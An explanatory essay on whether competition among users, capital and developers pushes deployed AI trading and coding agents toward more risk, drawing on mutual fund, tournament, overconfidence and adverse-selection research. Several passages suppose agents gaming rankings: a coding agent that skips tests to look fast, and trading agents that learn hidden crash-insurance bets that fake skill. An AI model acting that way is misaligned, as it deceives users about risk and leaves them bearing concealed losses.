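# Does competition make deployed AI agents take more risk?

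## Risk appetite and the ways a market selects agents

An AI agent is a software system that acts for a person or firm with little supervision, such as by placing orders, booking travel, or writing and running code. Many of these actions have uncertain outcomes, and agents can differ in how much uncertainty they accept. Because users and firms choose among agents, competition could change how much risk the agents in use accept, even if no developer set out to build a bolder or more cautious product. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from finance, where accounts and prices provide numerical records. A coding agent also takes a risk when it runs an untested change on a live database, but nobody publishes measurements of that risk.

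### Risk aversion and utility

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The coin flip pays $50 on average, so an agent that takes the $40 gives up $10 on average to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call an agent risk averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected amount. An agent that prefers $40 to this coin flip would also prefer $50 to it, so it is risk averse.

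The usual way to model this choice is with a utility function, which assigns a number u(x) to having x dollars. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If u is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent avoids risk. For example, if u(x) = √x, the sure $40 has a utility of √40, or about 6.3, and the coin flip has an expected utility of ½√100 + ½√0 = 5, so the agent takes the $40. It would take any sure sum above $25, because the first $50 adds about 7.1 units of utility and the second $50 adds only 2.9.

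Risk aversion comes in degrees. With the less curved function u(x) = x^0.9, the same coin flip is worth a sure $46, so the agent gambles rather than take $40, although it is still risk averse by the definition above. Risk appetite is the amount of uncertainty an agent accepts for a given expected gain, and it falls as risk aversion rises. A bold agent has more risk appetite than a cautious one, but both may be risk averse.

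A utility curve does not capture everything people dislike about risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) prefer other models in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, citing a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the first preference requires 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀. The second requires the reverse, so no utility curve produces both. An agent's risk appetite, measured on one gamble, may therefore not hold for all others.

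### Volatility, leverage, drawdown and the Sharpe ratio

Investors judge risk from an account's returns. Suppose a fund alternates between gaining 20% one year and losing 10% the next, while cash earns a safe 2%. The fund's average return is 5%. Each year's return is 15 points from that average, so the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) is 15%. The Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate, divided by volatility) is (5 − 2)/15 = 0.2. The drawdown (the fall in the fund's value from its previous peak) is 10% after each bad year.

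Leverage is exposure divided by the agent's own capital. An agent with $1,000 and a leverage of 2 borrows another $1,000 and holds $2,000 of the fund. If it borrows at 2% and resets its leverage every year, it earns 2 × 20 − 2 = 38% in a good year.

| Leverage | Good year | Bad year | Average return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Deepest drawdown | $1,000 after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
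| 1 | +20% | −10% | 5% | 15% | 0.2 | 10% | $1,166 |
| 2 | +38% | −22% | 8% | 30% | 0.2 | 22% | $1,159 |
| 4 | +74% | −46% | 14% | 60% | 0.2 | 49% | $883 |

The three agents have the same skill and differ only in how much leverage they use. They would tie in a ranking by Sharpe ratio. The most leveraged agent would rank first by average return but last by final wealth, because adding leverage beyond a certain exposure, the Kelly fraction, slows the long-run growth of wealth.

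### Disposition and instruction

A highly leveraged account is not enough to show that an agent is inclined to take risks, since the user may have asked for the leverage. An agent's disposition is what it does when its instructions leave it a choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which replicate their user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. If every agent were a perfect proxy, competition could reward agents only for matching their users' attitudes, and the level of risk in the market would be whatever the users wanted.

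Real instructions leave gaps, which Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, attribute to two causes. People cannot fully state what they want, and agents misread what people do state. They expect better models to misread less, but people may still be unable to put everything they want into words. The agent fills that gap with assumptions learned in training. How much it decides for itself depends on the request. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, gives examples from the US retail broker Robinhood. An agent told to buy $200 of Ford stock has nothing to decide about risk, while one asked to look for opportunities overnight chooses the asset, the size of each position and when to cut a loss.

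Experimenters have begun to measure how models' dispositions differ by giving several models the same vague instruction, which separates these dispositions from users' wishes.

### What is in use in late 2026

Software was taking risks with other people's money before language models existed. Robo-advisers use fixed rules to turn a client's answers to questions into a portfolio, which they then manage automatically. Trading algorithms place orders for banks, funds and specialist firms. Language-model agents are newer. They are large language models that can place orders in a retail customer's brokerage account.

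Several trading platforms launched AI agent trading within a few months of each other. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the launch at the US broker Public to 31 March 2026, at the crypto exchange Coinbase to 11 June, and at SoFi to late June. SoFi's product, Composer, runs predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed. Robinhood opened to outside agents on 27 May, at first for shares only, and confined each agent to a separate account funded by the customer (Robinhood, 2026). Webull and eToro also accept outside agents. In Europe, Scalable Capital became the first bank to let customers trade real money through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok on 25 August, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026).

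At the end of September, Robinhood went further and put agents inside its own app for all of its roughly 29 million customers. In the demonstration Roberts describes, the user chose among OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Customers approve each order by default but can turn approvals off. They bear the loss from a bad trade either way, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). A Finder guide lists options and crypto among the permitted assets, but not futures or multi-leg options (trades that combine several option contracts).

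According to Robinhood's figures in the same guide, about 200,000 customers have agent accounts and have traded more than $1.6 billion through them. These customers are under 1% of Robinhood's total, and they have traded about $8,000 each on average. Roberts also reports that agents transact on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Most of these transactions are very unlikely to be trades, because at $54 each, one day of them would exceed the $1.6 billion.

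Interactive Brokers, a broker with many professional clients, moved more slowly. It announced a link to Claude on 1 June (Interactive Brokers, 2026) and extended it to nearly any AI tool on 28 July (Interactive Brokers, 2026), but in both releases the client still had to approve each order. By late November it also offered trading without approvals, and Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* lists the conditions. The client must have an individual account without margin (borrowing from the broker), first approve at least ten of the AI's orders over two weeks, and fund a separate partition with cash. Short selling and penny stocks are not allowed.

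These rules prohibit leverage through borrowing, but both brokers allow options, which have leverage built in. An option to buy a share at $100 might cost $5. It doubles in value if the share is at $110 when the option expires, and is worthless if the share is at $100 or below. A bold agent can therefore still take large risks, up to losing everything in its account.

All of this concerns retail trading. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, found that professional traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

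### Three filters

Selection pressure is any process that makes agents with one disposition more common than agents with another. Three such processes, or filters, act on deployed agents.

Customers move to agents they like, choosing when they set one up and again whenever they add or withdraw money. Shahidi and colleagues expect benchmarks and word of mouth to guide these choices. Customers choosing a trading agent can also see its track record, and the leverage example shows how much their choice depends on which column of results they look at.

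Gains and losses change how much money each agent holds, even when no customer moves any. Suppose half of all customers' money is with agents at leverage 1 and half with agents at leverage 4, for an average of 2.5. After the good first year in the table, the agents at leverage 4 hold more of the money, and the money-weighted average rises to 2.8. After four years it has fallen to 2.3. The direction of this selection can therefore depend on when it is measured. The effect is also weaker for AI agents than for human traders, because one model may run thousands of accounts and remain available when some are empty, and customers can refill their accounts. For agents that hold no money, such as coding agents, this kind of selection has no direct counterpart.

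Developers keep, retrain or withdraw models, and one such decision can change the disposition behind every account that runs on the model. Deployers, the firms that offer agents to users or run them for themselves, have similar power when they choose which models to make available. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that reckless agents can expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability, which is a reason to remove them. The strength of that reason is unsettled. Robinhood treats connected agents as third-party tools that it does not supervise. In June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about such arrangements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

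### What selection requires

For any of these filters to change the average, agents must differ, the differences must last, and success must depend on them. An identity that biologists know as the Price equation makes this exact. Let b be an agent's boldness, for instance its leverage, and let w be the factor by which the money it manages grows, through returns, deposits and withdrawals. Weight every agent by its starting share of the money. Then the change in average boldness is

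Δ(average b) = Cov(w, b) / (average w) + (average of w × Δb) / (average w)

The covariance term measures selection, which is the shift of money toward bolder or more cautious agents. The other term measures changes in the agents themselves, as when a developer retrains a model. In the good first year of the example, w is 1.20 for the cautious agents and 1.74 for the bold ones. Dividing the covariance, 0.405, by the average growth, 1.47, gives the rise of 0.28 from 2.5 to about 2.8.

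The covariance between boldness and growth is zero if all agents are equally bold, however readily customers switch, or if growth is unrelated to boldness. If every update reshuffles the models' dispositions, customers who moved to the boldest model last year may be using the most cautious one this year.

Agents' success can be correlated with their risk appetite by coincidence. Robinhood planned to offer GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 while charging for the other models. If the price draws customers, Luna's risk appetite will become more common, even though nobody chose Luna for it. Anyone who compared only the average risk appetite before and after could wrongly conclude that customers prefer bold agents, or cautious ones.

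### Adverse selection in two senses

Customers can see some things about an agent but not others, so adverse selection is relevant here. It occurs when the better informed side of a deal chooses when and what to trade, and this harms the less informed side. The term has two uses that apply to agents.

Buyers in some markets cannot see quality, as with used cars. If half the cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and buyers cannot tell which is which, they will offer about $7,000. Owners of good cars then keep them, and only the $4,000 cars remain for sale. Customers who cannot see an agent's hidden risks are in the same position, so a developer who pays for careful testing may be unable to recover the cost.

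The other involves market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell and profit from the gap between their two prices. Suppose one quotes $99.95 to buy a share and $100.05 to sell it. It expects to earn 5 cents on an uninformed order, meaning an order from someone with no new information. If a trader who has just read good news pays $100.05 for a share now worth $101, the market maker loses 95 cents, as much as it expects to earn on 19 uninformed orders. Market makers pay Robinhood for its customers' orders because those orders seldom signal a broader market move. The Information suggests that agents that react to news faster than people could lower these payments, while agents with predictable strategies might be attractive to trade against. A broker may therefore have a financial interest in which agents its customers use.

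### Three quantities that can diverge

"More risk" can mean that the average agent becomes bolder, that agents differ more in how bold they are, or that the market as a whole becomes more volatile. Suppose ten agents manage equal sums, five at leverage 1 and five at leverage 3, and each holds a different asset with a volatility of 15%. If the assets move independently, the combined money has a volatility of 15% × √(5 × 1² + 5 × 3²)/10, or about 10.6%. If competition then pushes every agent down to leverage 1 and they all end up holding the same asset, average leverage halves and the agents no longer differ in boldness, but the volatility of the combined money rises to 15%. The reverse change would make the average agent bolder while lowering the total risk.

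The next question is whether customers, capital and developers raise or lower each of these quantities. Evidence that users prefer bold agents would bear on average boldness, but not on whether those agents all hold the same thing.

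## The case that competition for customers rewards risk-taking

Customers who choose an agent by its past returns will often end up with a risky one, because the highest returns in any year tend to go to agents that took large risks and were lucky. Average risk-taking can therefore rise even if no customer wants more risk.

### A ranking of agents without skill

Suppose 100 trading agents have no skill, so each has an expected return of zero, the same as cash. Fifty are cautious, with a volatility of 10% a year, and fifty are bold, with a volatility of 30%. Each agent's returns follow a bell curve and are independent of the others'. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best cautious agent should gain about 22% and the best bold one about 67%.

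| | 50 cautious agents | 50 bold agents |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 10% | 30% |
| Expected return of the best agent | +22% | +67% |
| Expected return of the worst agent | −22% | −67% |
| Average number in the top ten by return | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Average number in the bottom ten by return | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Average number in the top ten by Sharpe ratio | 5 | 5 |

Agents that take more risk also fill nearly all of the bottom ten places, but nobody copies an agent at the bottom of a list. A customer who reads only the top of the list sees the possible gains from risk-taking but not the possible losses.

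Agents with higher expected returns can rank below bolder ones. If each cautious agent had an expected return of 10% and each bold agent's were still zero, about eight of the top ten would be bold. Ranking the agents by their average return over four years would cut that to about six, because averaging partly removes the effect of luck but not of skill. If no agent had any skill, the longer record would not change the number of bold agents to expect in the top ten, because it would narrow the spread of both groups' returns in the same proportion.

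Ranking by Sharpe ratio removes the effect. Dividing each return by the agent's volatility gives both groups the same bell curve, so each group takes five of the top ten places on average. This requires an accurate estimate of volatility, which is hard to get if an agent's rare large losses have not happened yet.

The example also assumes that each agent's luck is independent of the others'. If every agent held the same shares, the bold ones would fill the top ten in a rising market and the bottom ten in a falling one, so a ranking drawn up after a crash would favor cautious agents.

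The ranking's effect on the market depends on how customers respond to it. Suppose all 100 agents start with equal sums, and each year the top ten attract 50% more money while the others keep what they have. Leaving aside trading gains and losses, the bold agents' share of the money rises from 50% to about 52% in the first year and about 71% after ten. But if the bottom ten also lose half their money each year, the bold agents' withdrawals match their inflows on average, and selection favors neither group. The argument therefore holds only if winners gain more customers than losers lose.

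### How customers of mutual funds respond to returns

Mutual funds offer a long record of such choices. In *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, Sirri and Tufano (1998) studied 690 US equity funds from 1971 to 1990. Each year they ranked every fund by its return among funds with the same objective, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They estimated how a fund's flows the next year, as a percentage of its assets, varied with its rank. They allowed a different slope in each fifth of the ranking and controlled for the fund's size, fees and volatility, and for flows into funds of its type.

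In the top fifth of funds by performance, a fund that ranked five percentiles higher attracted extra money worth 8.4% of its assets. Elsewhere in the ranking, the same step brought in between 0 and 1.4%. Rank made almost no difference in the bottom fifth, so the worst fund's flows were barely lower than those of a fund at the 15th percentile. Economists call this pattern convex, because the curve of flows against performance gets steeper toward the top.

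The pattern could have come from missing data, since the data vendor had dropped most funds that closed. For 1987 to 1990, however, Sirri and Tufano also had records of 58 closed funds. They counted each closure as an outflow of all the fund's money and still found that flows were much less sensitive to performance among poor performers than among good ones.

A fund company usually charges a fixed percentage of the assets it manages. A very good year brings in new customers and their fees, while a very bad year drives few customers away. These convex flows make the company's income resemble a call option, a contract whose holder gains when a price rises but can lose only what the contract cost.

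Sirri and Tufano's estimates show how much a fund could gain by taking more risk. Compared with finishing last, a fund that always finishes in the middle of the ranking attracts about 5% of its assets in extra money each year. A riskier fund that finishes at the 10th percentile in half of years and at the 90th in the other half attracts about 0% in the bad years and 26% in the good ones, or 13% on average. The two funds have the same average rank, but the riskier one grows about 8 percentage points faster.

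Customers seem to dislike volatility in itself, which may offset some of this gain. Each additional percentage point of monthly volatility, which averaged 5%, was associated with inflows about one point lower, though this estimate was only marginally significant. At that rate, the bolder fund's monthly volatility would have to be nearly 8 points higher than the other's to cancel its advantage.

The asymmetry remained when Sirri and Tufano ranked funds by Jensen's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the fund's market exposure would have earned. Flows again rose steeply only in the top fifth, and raw returns still helped predict flows when both measures were in the same regression. Alpha would not fix the ranking of the 100 agents, because it removes only luck that comes from the whole market, and each agent's luck is separate.

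Part of the asymmetry may come from marketing. Ordinary savers do not compare hundreds of funds, so they find the ones that appear in advertisements and magazines. Sirri and Tufano found that flows responded most strongly to high returns at funds with high fees, and they took high fees as a sign of heavy marketing. Berk and Tonks (2007), in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, found that some customers stay with poorly performing funds. Funds that had done badly two years in a row tended to keep doing badly, which Berk and Tonks attributed to their investors' unwillingness to withdraw money.

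### Whether the curve is convex

Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, rejected this account. They argued that earlier researchers had created the bend by pooling funds whose customers respond with different strength. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose young funds grow by 20% plus twice their return relative to the average fund, while old funds grow by half their relative return. Suppose also that half of the funds 10 points above average are young, as are half of those 10 points below, while all the funds in the middle are old. The average flow is then 22.5% at the top, zero in the middle and −2.5% at the bottom. The pooled curve looks convex, but each fund's own flows follow a straight line, so no fund would attract more money on average by gambling.

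Spiegel and Zhang avoided the problem by measuring flows as the change in each fund's share of the market. They found that flows rise in a straight line with performance. If they are right, a bold fund loses as many customers in bad years as it gains in good ones, and the incentive to gamble disappears.

Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, replied with better data. Earlier researchers had inferred flows from changes in a fund's size, but Yadav and Covachev used the sales and redemptions (withdrawals) that US funds reported to their regulator from 2000 to 2013. They found that the curve relating flows to performance bends under both measures of flows, for young, small funds and for the rest. They also showed that one measure, the change in market share, is a linear function of the older one, so the two should give the same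 answer.

But their curve differs from Sirri and Tufano's at the bottom, where customers withdrew money quickly as returns got worse. Flows responded strongly to performance in the top and bottom thirds of the ranking, and only weakly in the middle third. A fund just below the top third would therefore gain by gambling, because it could attract much more money if it did well and would lose little if it did badly. A fund just above the bottom third would be better off avoiding risk.

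This weakens the case that competition for customers pushes funds toward more risk. Good performers still attract disproportionate sums, but the newer data do not fit the assumption that customers ignore bad results. Whether risky funds gain customers overall depends on whether the curve relating customer inflows to performance is steeper at the top or at the bottom. For AI agents, both slopes are open questions, though copy-trading experiments give some evidence on the top one.

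### Funds that raise their risk during the year

If top finishers attract more of investors' money or earn larger bonuses, fund managers have a reason to change their risk when they fall behind. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business, the finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical bonus. A manager in the top quarter of a peer group at the end of the year earns an extra 100% of base salary, one in the next quarter earns 50%, and one in the bottom half earns nothing. A manager who is below the median in July is already unlikely to get a bonus and so loses little by gambling, while one who is ahead may prefer to protect the lead.

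Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 growth-oriented funds, using data from 1976 to 1991. They treated each year as a separate tournament, and classed funds as winners or losers by whether their return up to mid-year was above or below the median. They then divided the volatility of each fund's returns in the rest of the year by their volatility in the first part, and counted the ratio as high if it was above the median. Losers increased their volatility more than winners did, whereas the two groups would have been equally likely to have a high ratio if managers had ignored their position. The difference was larger in the later years of the sample, which they link to growing media attention to fund rankings from the mid-1980s.

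In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, Chevalier and Ellison (1997) estimated the shape of the flow curve for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992, without assuming a particular formula. They used it to work out whether a fund would attract more money by raising or lowering its risk, given its return so far that year. They then compared the shares that funds held in September and December, and found that funds had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in the direction that would attract more money according to the curve.

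The data on holdings matter because volatility is hard to measure from a few monthly returns. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the mid-year comparison with daily returns, and the difference between losers and winners disappeared. He traced the earlier result to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. If a fund moves by about 1% a day and each day is independent, its monthly volatility is about 4.6%. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.2, gains tend to follow gains and losses tend to follow losses, so monthly volatility rises to about 5.6% even though the daily moves are no larger. Volatility measured from monthly returns can therefore change without any manager choosing to change risk.

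Studies after Busse's reached mixed results, which Ma, Tang and Wang review in *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2024). Schwarz (2012) found that the way researchers had sorted funds into winners and losers biased their results. After correcting for this, he too found that mid-year losers increased their risk. Kempf and Ruenzi (2008) found the same pattern within large fund companies, but in small ones mid-year winners raised their risk more. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2011) found that funds that shifted their risk went on to perform worse, so customers did not benefit from the shifts.

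Fear of dismissal works against the incentive to gamble. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison) found that young managers were more likely to lose their jobs if their fund's risk was unusual for its type, and that they stayed closer to the norm than older managers did. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* found that managers took less risk relative to their peers when their jobs were in more danger, other things equal. Managers with very good or very poor past performance tended to take more risk. The successful ones may have done so because their jobs were safe.

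### From funds to AI agents

The fund studies describe two processes that would work differently among AI agents. In a tournament, a manager reacts to an incentive. A language-model agent earns no bonus, so its developer or deployer would have to react instead, for example by retraining the model or changing its instructions. The ranking example works even if agents' dispositions are fixed, as long as customers can see past returns and move money to the agents with the best returns.

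The option-like payoff may apply more directly to developers. A developer that charges per user or per transaction earns more when an agent's good year attracts customers, while the customers bear the trading losses. The developer could also offer several agents with different strategies and advertise whichever did best. With ten independent agents that have no skill, it can expect the best to finish about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, which is a gain of 15% at a volatility of 10% and 46% at a volatility of 30%. More volatile agents therefore give the developer a better result to advertise, but they also produce worse failures, which can damage its reputation.

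Better search tools might weaken the effect. Ma and colleagues describe work by Huang, Wei and Yan, who found in 2007 that customers responded less to very high returns, and more to middling ones, at funds that were easier to learn about. AI assistants could make agents easier to compare and also report their Sharpe ratios. Firms that buy agents may also be less drawn to last year's top performer than retail customers are. Del Guercio and Tkac found in 2002 that flows responded less to performance among managers of pension money than at mutual funds.

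The same kind of selection could affect agents that do not trade, but only if customers see the benefits of risk-taking sooner or more clearly than the harms. A coding agent that skips tests finishes more tasks in an hour, so it would place near the top of a ranking by speed. The faults it leaves in the code may take months to appear. The evidence from funds cannot show how often buyers rank coding agents by speed, or how they react when they discover the faults.

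### Delegating to an overconfident trader

Boldness can also raise profits by changing how rivals behave. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, modeled two traders who both have private information about an asset. One overestimates how precise his information is, so he trades too much on it. Kyle and Wang showed that this overconfident trader can earn more than his rational rival, and more than he would earn if he were rational himself.

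A simplified example shows why. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1. A rational trader weighs the gain on each extra share against the higher price he will pay for all of them. If both are rational, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, leaving each trader a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000.

Now suppose one trader mistakenly believes the share is worth $15 more than its price, and his rival knows that he believes it. The overconfident trader buys 6,000 shares. The rival expects this large order to push the price up, so he cuts his own order to 3,000. The price rises by $9, leaving a profit of $3 a share. The overconfident trader earns $18,000 and his rational rival earns $9,000.

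| Profits (first firm, second firm) | Second firm's trader is rational | Second firm's trader is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's trader is rational | $16,000, $16,000 | $9,000, $18,000 |
| First firm's trader is overconfident | $18,000, $9,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

The mistake works as a commitment. A rational trader could announce he will buy 6,000 shares, but the rival would not believe him, because once the rival cut back to 3,000, the rational trader would do better buying 4,500. An overconfident trader really will buy 6,000. A firm can therefore gain by delegating its trading to someone with a bias it does not share.

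The rival firm can do the same, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more with an overconfident trader, whatever the other does. Against a rational trader, it earns $18,000 instead of $16,000, and against an overconfident one, it earns $10,000 instead of $9,000. If both firms use overconfident traders, each buys 5,000 shares and earns $10,000, which is $6,000 less than if both had used rational ones. Kyle and Wang found that this dilemma arises for some parameter values in their model, and concluded that overconfidence can survive in the long run.

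The result holds only under several conditions. The traders must be large enough to move the price, or the rival has no reason to cut back. The bias must also be moderate. In the example, a trader who thought the share was worth $18 more than its price would earn $16,000, no more than a rational one, and a larger error would cost him money. *Overconfidence and Delegated Portfolio Management* (Palomino and Sadrieh, 2003) points out that the result also assumes that others can observe the overconfidence and that the trader's incentives match the firm's. The paper also notes that overconfidence lowers expected returns when traders with market power do not trade at the same time.

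Palomino and Sadrieh then dropped the assumption that incentives match and let the firm design the trader's pay. When the firm can observe overconfidence, they found conditions under which the best contract makes rational and overconfident traders choose the same trades. The firm may still prefer overconfident traders, because they overrate their chance of earning a bonus and so accept cheaper contracts. Overconfidence may also be profitable without a duopoly. Hirshleifer and Luo, in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, argue that overconfident traders are better than rational ones at exploiting the mispricing that uninformed traders cause.

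Software could satisfy some of these conditions more easily than people do. A firm can set an agent's behavior in training or in its instructions, so it does not need a bonus scheme to align the agent's incentives. Rivals can test a publicly available model to learn how aggressively it trades. But a firm can change an agent's instructions quickly and in secret, which makes the commitment less believable. The condition about size rules out most retail agents, whose trades are far too small to make another trader hold back. If the argument applies to AI agents at all, it is most likely to apply to those of large trading firms in thinly traded markets.

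### Pressure on cautious users to keep up

So far, customers have chosen bold agents for their results. A cautious person might also adopt one unwillingly, because other people already have. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that bold agents may force cautious people to keep up, just as a driver who would rather go slowly may feel obliged to speed up when most cars exceed the speed limit.

Buying a house shows how agents could create this pressure. Suppose two people each use an agent to bid for the same house at a fixed price. If the house is sound, it is worth $30,000 more than the price to either buyer. There is a 10% chance of a hidden fault, which would leave the buyer $20,000 worse off. A cautious agent makes its offer conditional on an inspection and withdraws if the inspection finds the fault. A bold agent waives the inspection, which the seller prefers.

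If both agents are cautious, each buyer has an even chance of being chosen and an expected gain of $13,500. If only one is bold, its buyer's expected gain rises to $25,000 and the other buyer gets nothing. The cautious buyer's best reply is to use a bold agent too, and both then have an expected gain of $12,500. Each now bears the risk of a fault without any advantage over the other. An agent that perfectly matched its user's attitude to risk would not prevent this, because the user would have a good reason to tell it to take the risk.

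*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of the concern. It lists selection pressures as one of seven risk factors when many AI agents interact, and risk-seeking as one of the traits that competition could select. Agents can be selected during training as well as by the people who deploy and use them. A developer could therefore produce risk-seeking agents before any customer chooses one, for instance by training them in contests where only the winner scores. Hammond and colleagues recommend simulating selection pressures and testing agents against varied opponents.

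The pressure to keep up depends on how much one person's success comes at another's expense. It is strong in auctions, negotiations and races to release a product, where a bold rival can take the whole prize. It is weaker in ordinary investing, where a neighbor's agent using leverage does not reduce the return on a saver's cautious portfolio, although the saver may envy the neighbor after a good year.

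## Adverse selection when buyers cannot see the risk

Ranking agents by Sharpe ratio would remove the advantage of taking more risk if customers could measure each agent's volatility. But an agent that risks a large, rare loss may show almost no volatility for years. Customers then see its returns but not its risk, and cautious agents can disappear from the market even though every customer would prefer them if they could see the risk.

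### From used cars to trading agents

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can stop all used cars from selling, not only the good ones. Suppose the used cars in a town are worth anywhere from nothing to $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers, who can't tell the cars apart. Both sides could gain from the sale of every car. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at $10,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, more owners withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only $5,625 to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

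Hidden risk in a trading agent can cause more trouble than a hidden fault in a car, because the risk makes the agent look better than a careful one in every year without a loss, whereas the fault doesn't make the car look any better than a good one.

Suppose 100 agents manage $10 million each. Fifty are cautious and earn the safe rate. The other fifty also take a bet each year that adds 4% to their money with probability 1/1.04, or about 96%, and otherwise loses everything. The bet is fair, because 1.04 × 1/1.04 = 1, so these agents have no skill. After a year, about 48 of them have beaten the safe rate by 4% and two have lost everything. The cautious agents look mediocre beside the 48 survivors.

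If customers then move a fifth of the cautious agents' money to the survivors each year, the cautious agents' share of all the money falls from 50% to about 16% in five years, ignoring interest. A developer that charges 1% a year and spends $50,000 a year on a cautious agent might start with an income of $100,000, but after four years that falls to about $41,000, and it must withdraw the agent or start taking the bet. Customers could stop this if they knew that the failed agents and the survivors were taking the same bet.

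### Imitating skill with a fair bet

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, examined how this kind of bet affects contracts that reward investment managers for high returns. An unskilled manager who takes the 4% bet every year survives five years with probability 1/1.04⁵, or about 82%. If he survives, his record is identical to that of a skilled manager who reliably beats the safe rate by 4%. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), proves that he can imitate any series of returns above a benchmark in this way. His chance of success is 1 divided by the series' growth relative to the benchmark.

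| Excess return imitated | Record intact after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 4% a year | 82% | 68% | 46% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% a year | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A manager can easily fake a modest record but would struggle to fake a spectacular one for long. More frequent reports do not make faking harder, because the manager can split the yearly bet into 365 daily ones with the same overall chance of survival.

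Options make such bets easy to build. In an example from Foster and Young, a manager called Oz has $100 million. He sells 111 contracts for $100,000 each, and each pays the buyer $1 million if the stock market rises by more than a certain amount that year, which has a 10% probability. He puts this money and the original $100 million in Treasury bills that yield 4%. He has a 90% chance of owing nothing, in which case the fund grows to about $115.5 million. Otherwise he owes $111 million, and about $4.5 million remains. With fees of 2% of assets and 20% of returns above the Treasury rate, Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million over five years, and he has a 59% chance of finishing them without the fund crashing.

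A manager can do much the same without meaning to deceive anyone. Selling insurance against market crashes brings steady income and an occasional large loss. Foster and Young cite a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik in which many hedge funds' returns resembled this pattern. A trading agent could learn the strategy in training. If a developer tests many versions in a simulated market that never crashes and keeps the one that earns the most, it may well be one that sells crash insurance.

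*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models a manager who can secretly choose any pattern of gains and losses. In the model, the manager does best by taking hidden tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Managers are more likely to do this when they are impatient and when their skills would work on larger sums, because a good reputation then brings in more profit. Scale matters for AI agents because a developer can serve extra accounts at little cost, at least until so much money follows a strategy that it stops working.

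### Fees, penalties and disclosure

Suppose a skilled manager would earn $10 million in fees by beating her benchmark by 3% a year for ten years. An imitator has a 74% chance of producing the same record, so his expected fees are at least $7.4 million. Paying both only at the end of the ten years doesn't change his odds. Requiring him to invest his own money in the fund costs him nothing on average, because the bet is fair. He may also be able to offset the risk with trades elsewhere.

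Foster and Young prove that no penalty for a crash can deter imitators without also deterring skilled managers, assuming that imitators care only about their average gain. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million for five years and forfeits it if the fund crashes. The skilled manager, who can beat the safe rate by 4% a year, could have earned an extra $2.17 million by investing the deposit herself, so she will not accept a lower fee. The imitator has an 82.2% chance of earning the fee and a 17.8% chance of losing $10 million, so he also breaks even at a fee of $2.17 million. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore attracts him as well. Imitators who dislike risk would be easier to deter.

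The result also depends on the skilled manager earning more on the deposit than the imitator can, an advantage that many other kinds of agent don't have. For example, skill at building careful coding agents doesn't help a developer earn more interest on a deposit. A careful developer might accept a fee of $1 million, while a careless one with a 17.8% chance of forfeiting $10 million would still need a fee of $2.17 million. Penalties could therefore separate careful developers from careless ones, if the developers can afford the deposit and customers can prove who caused the damage.

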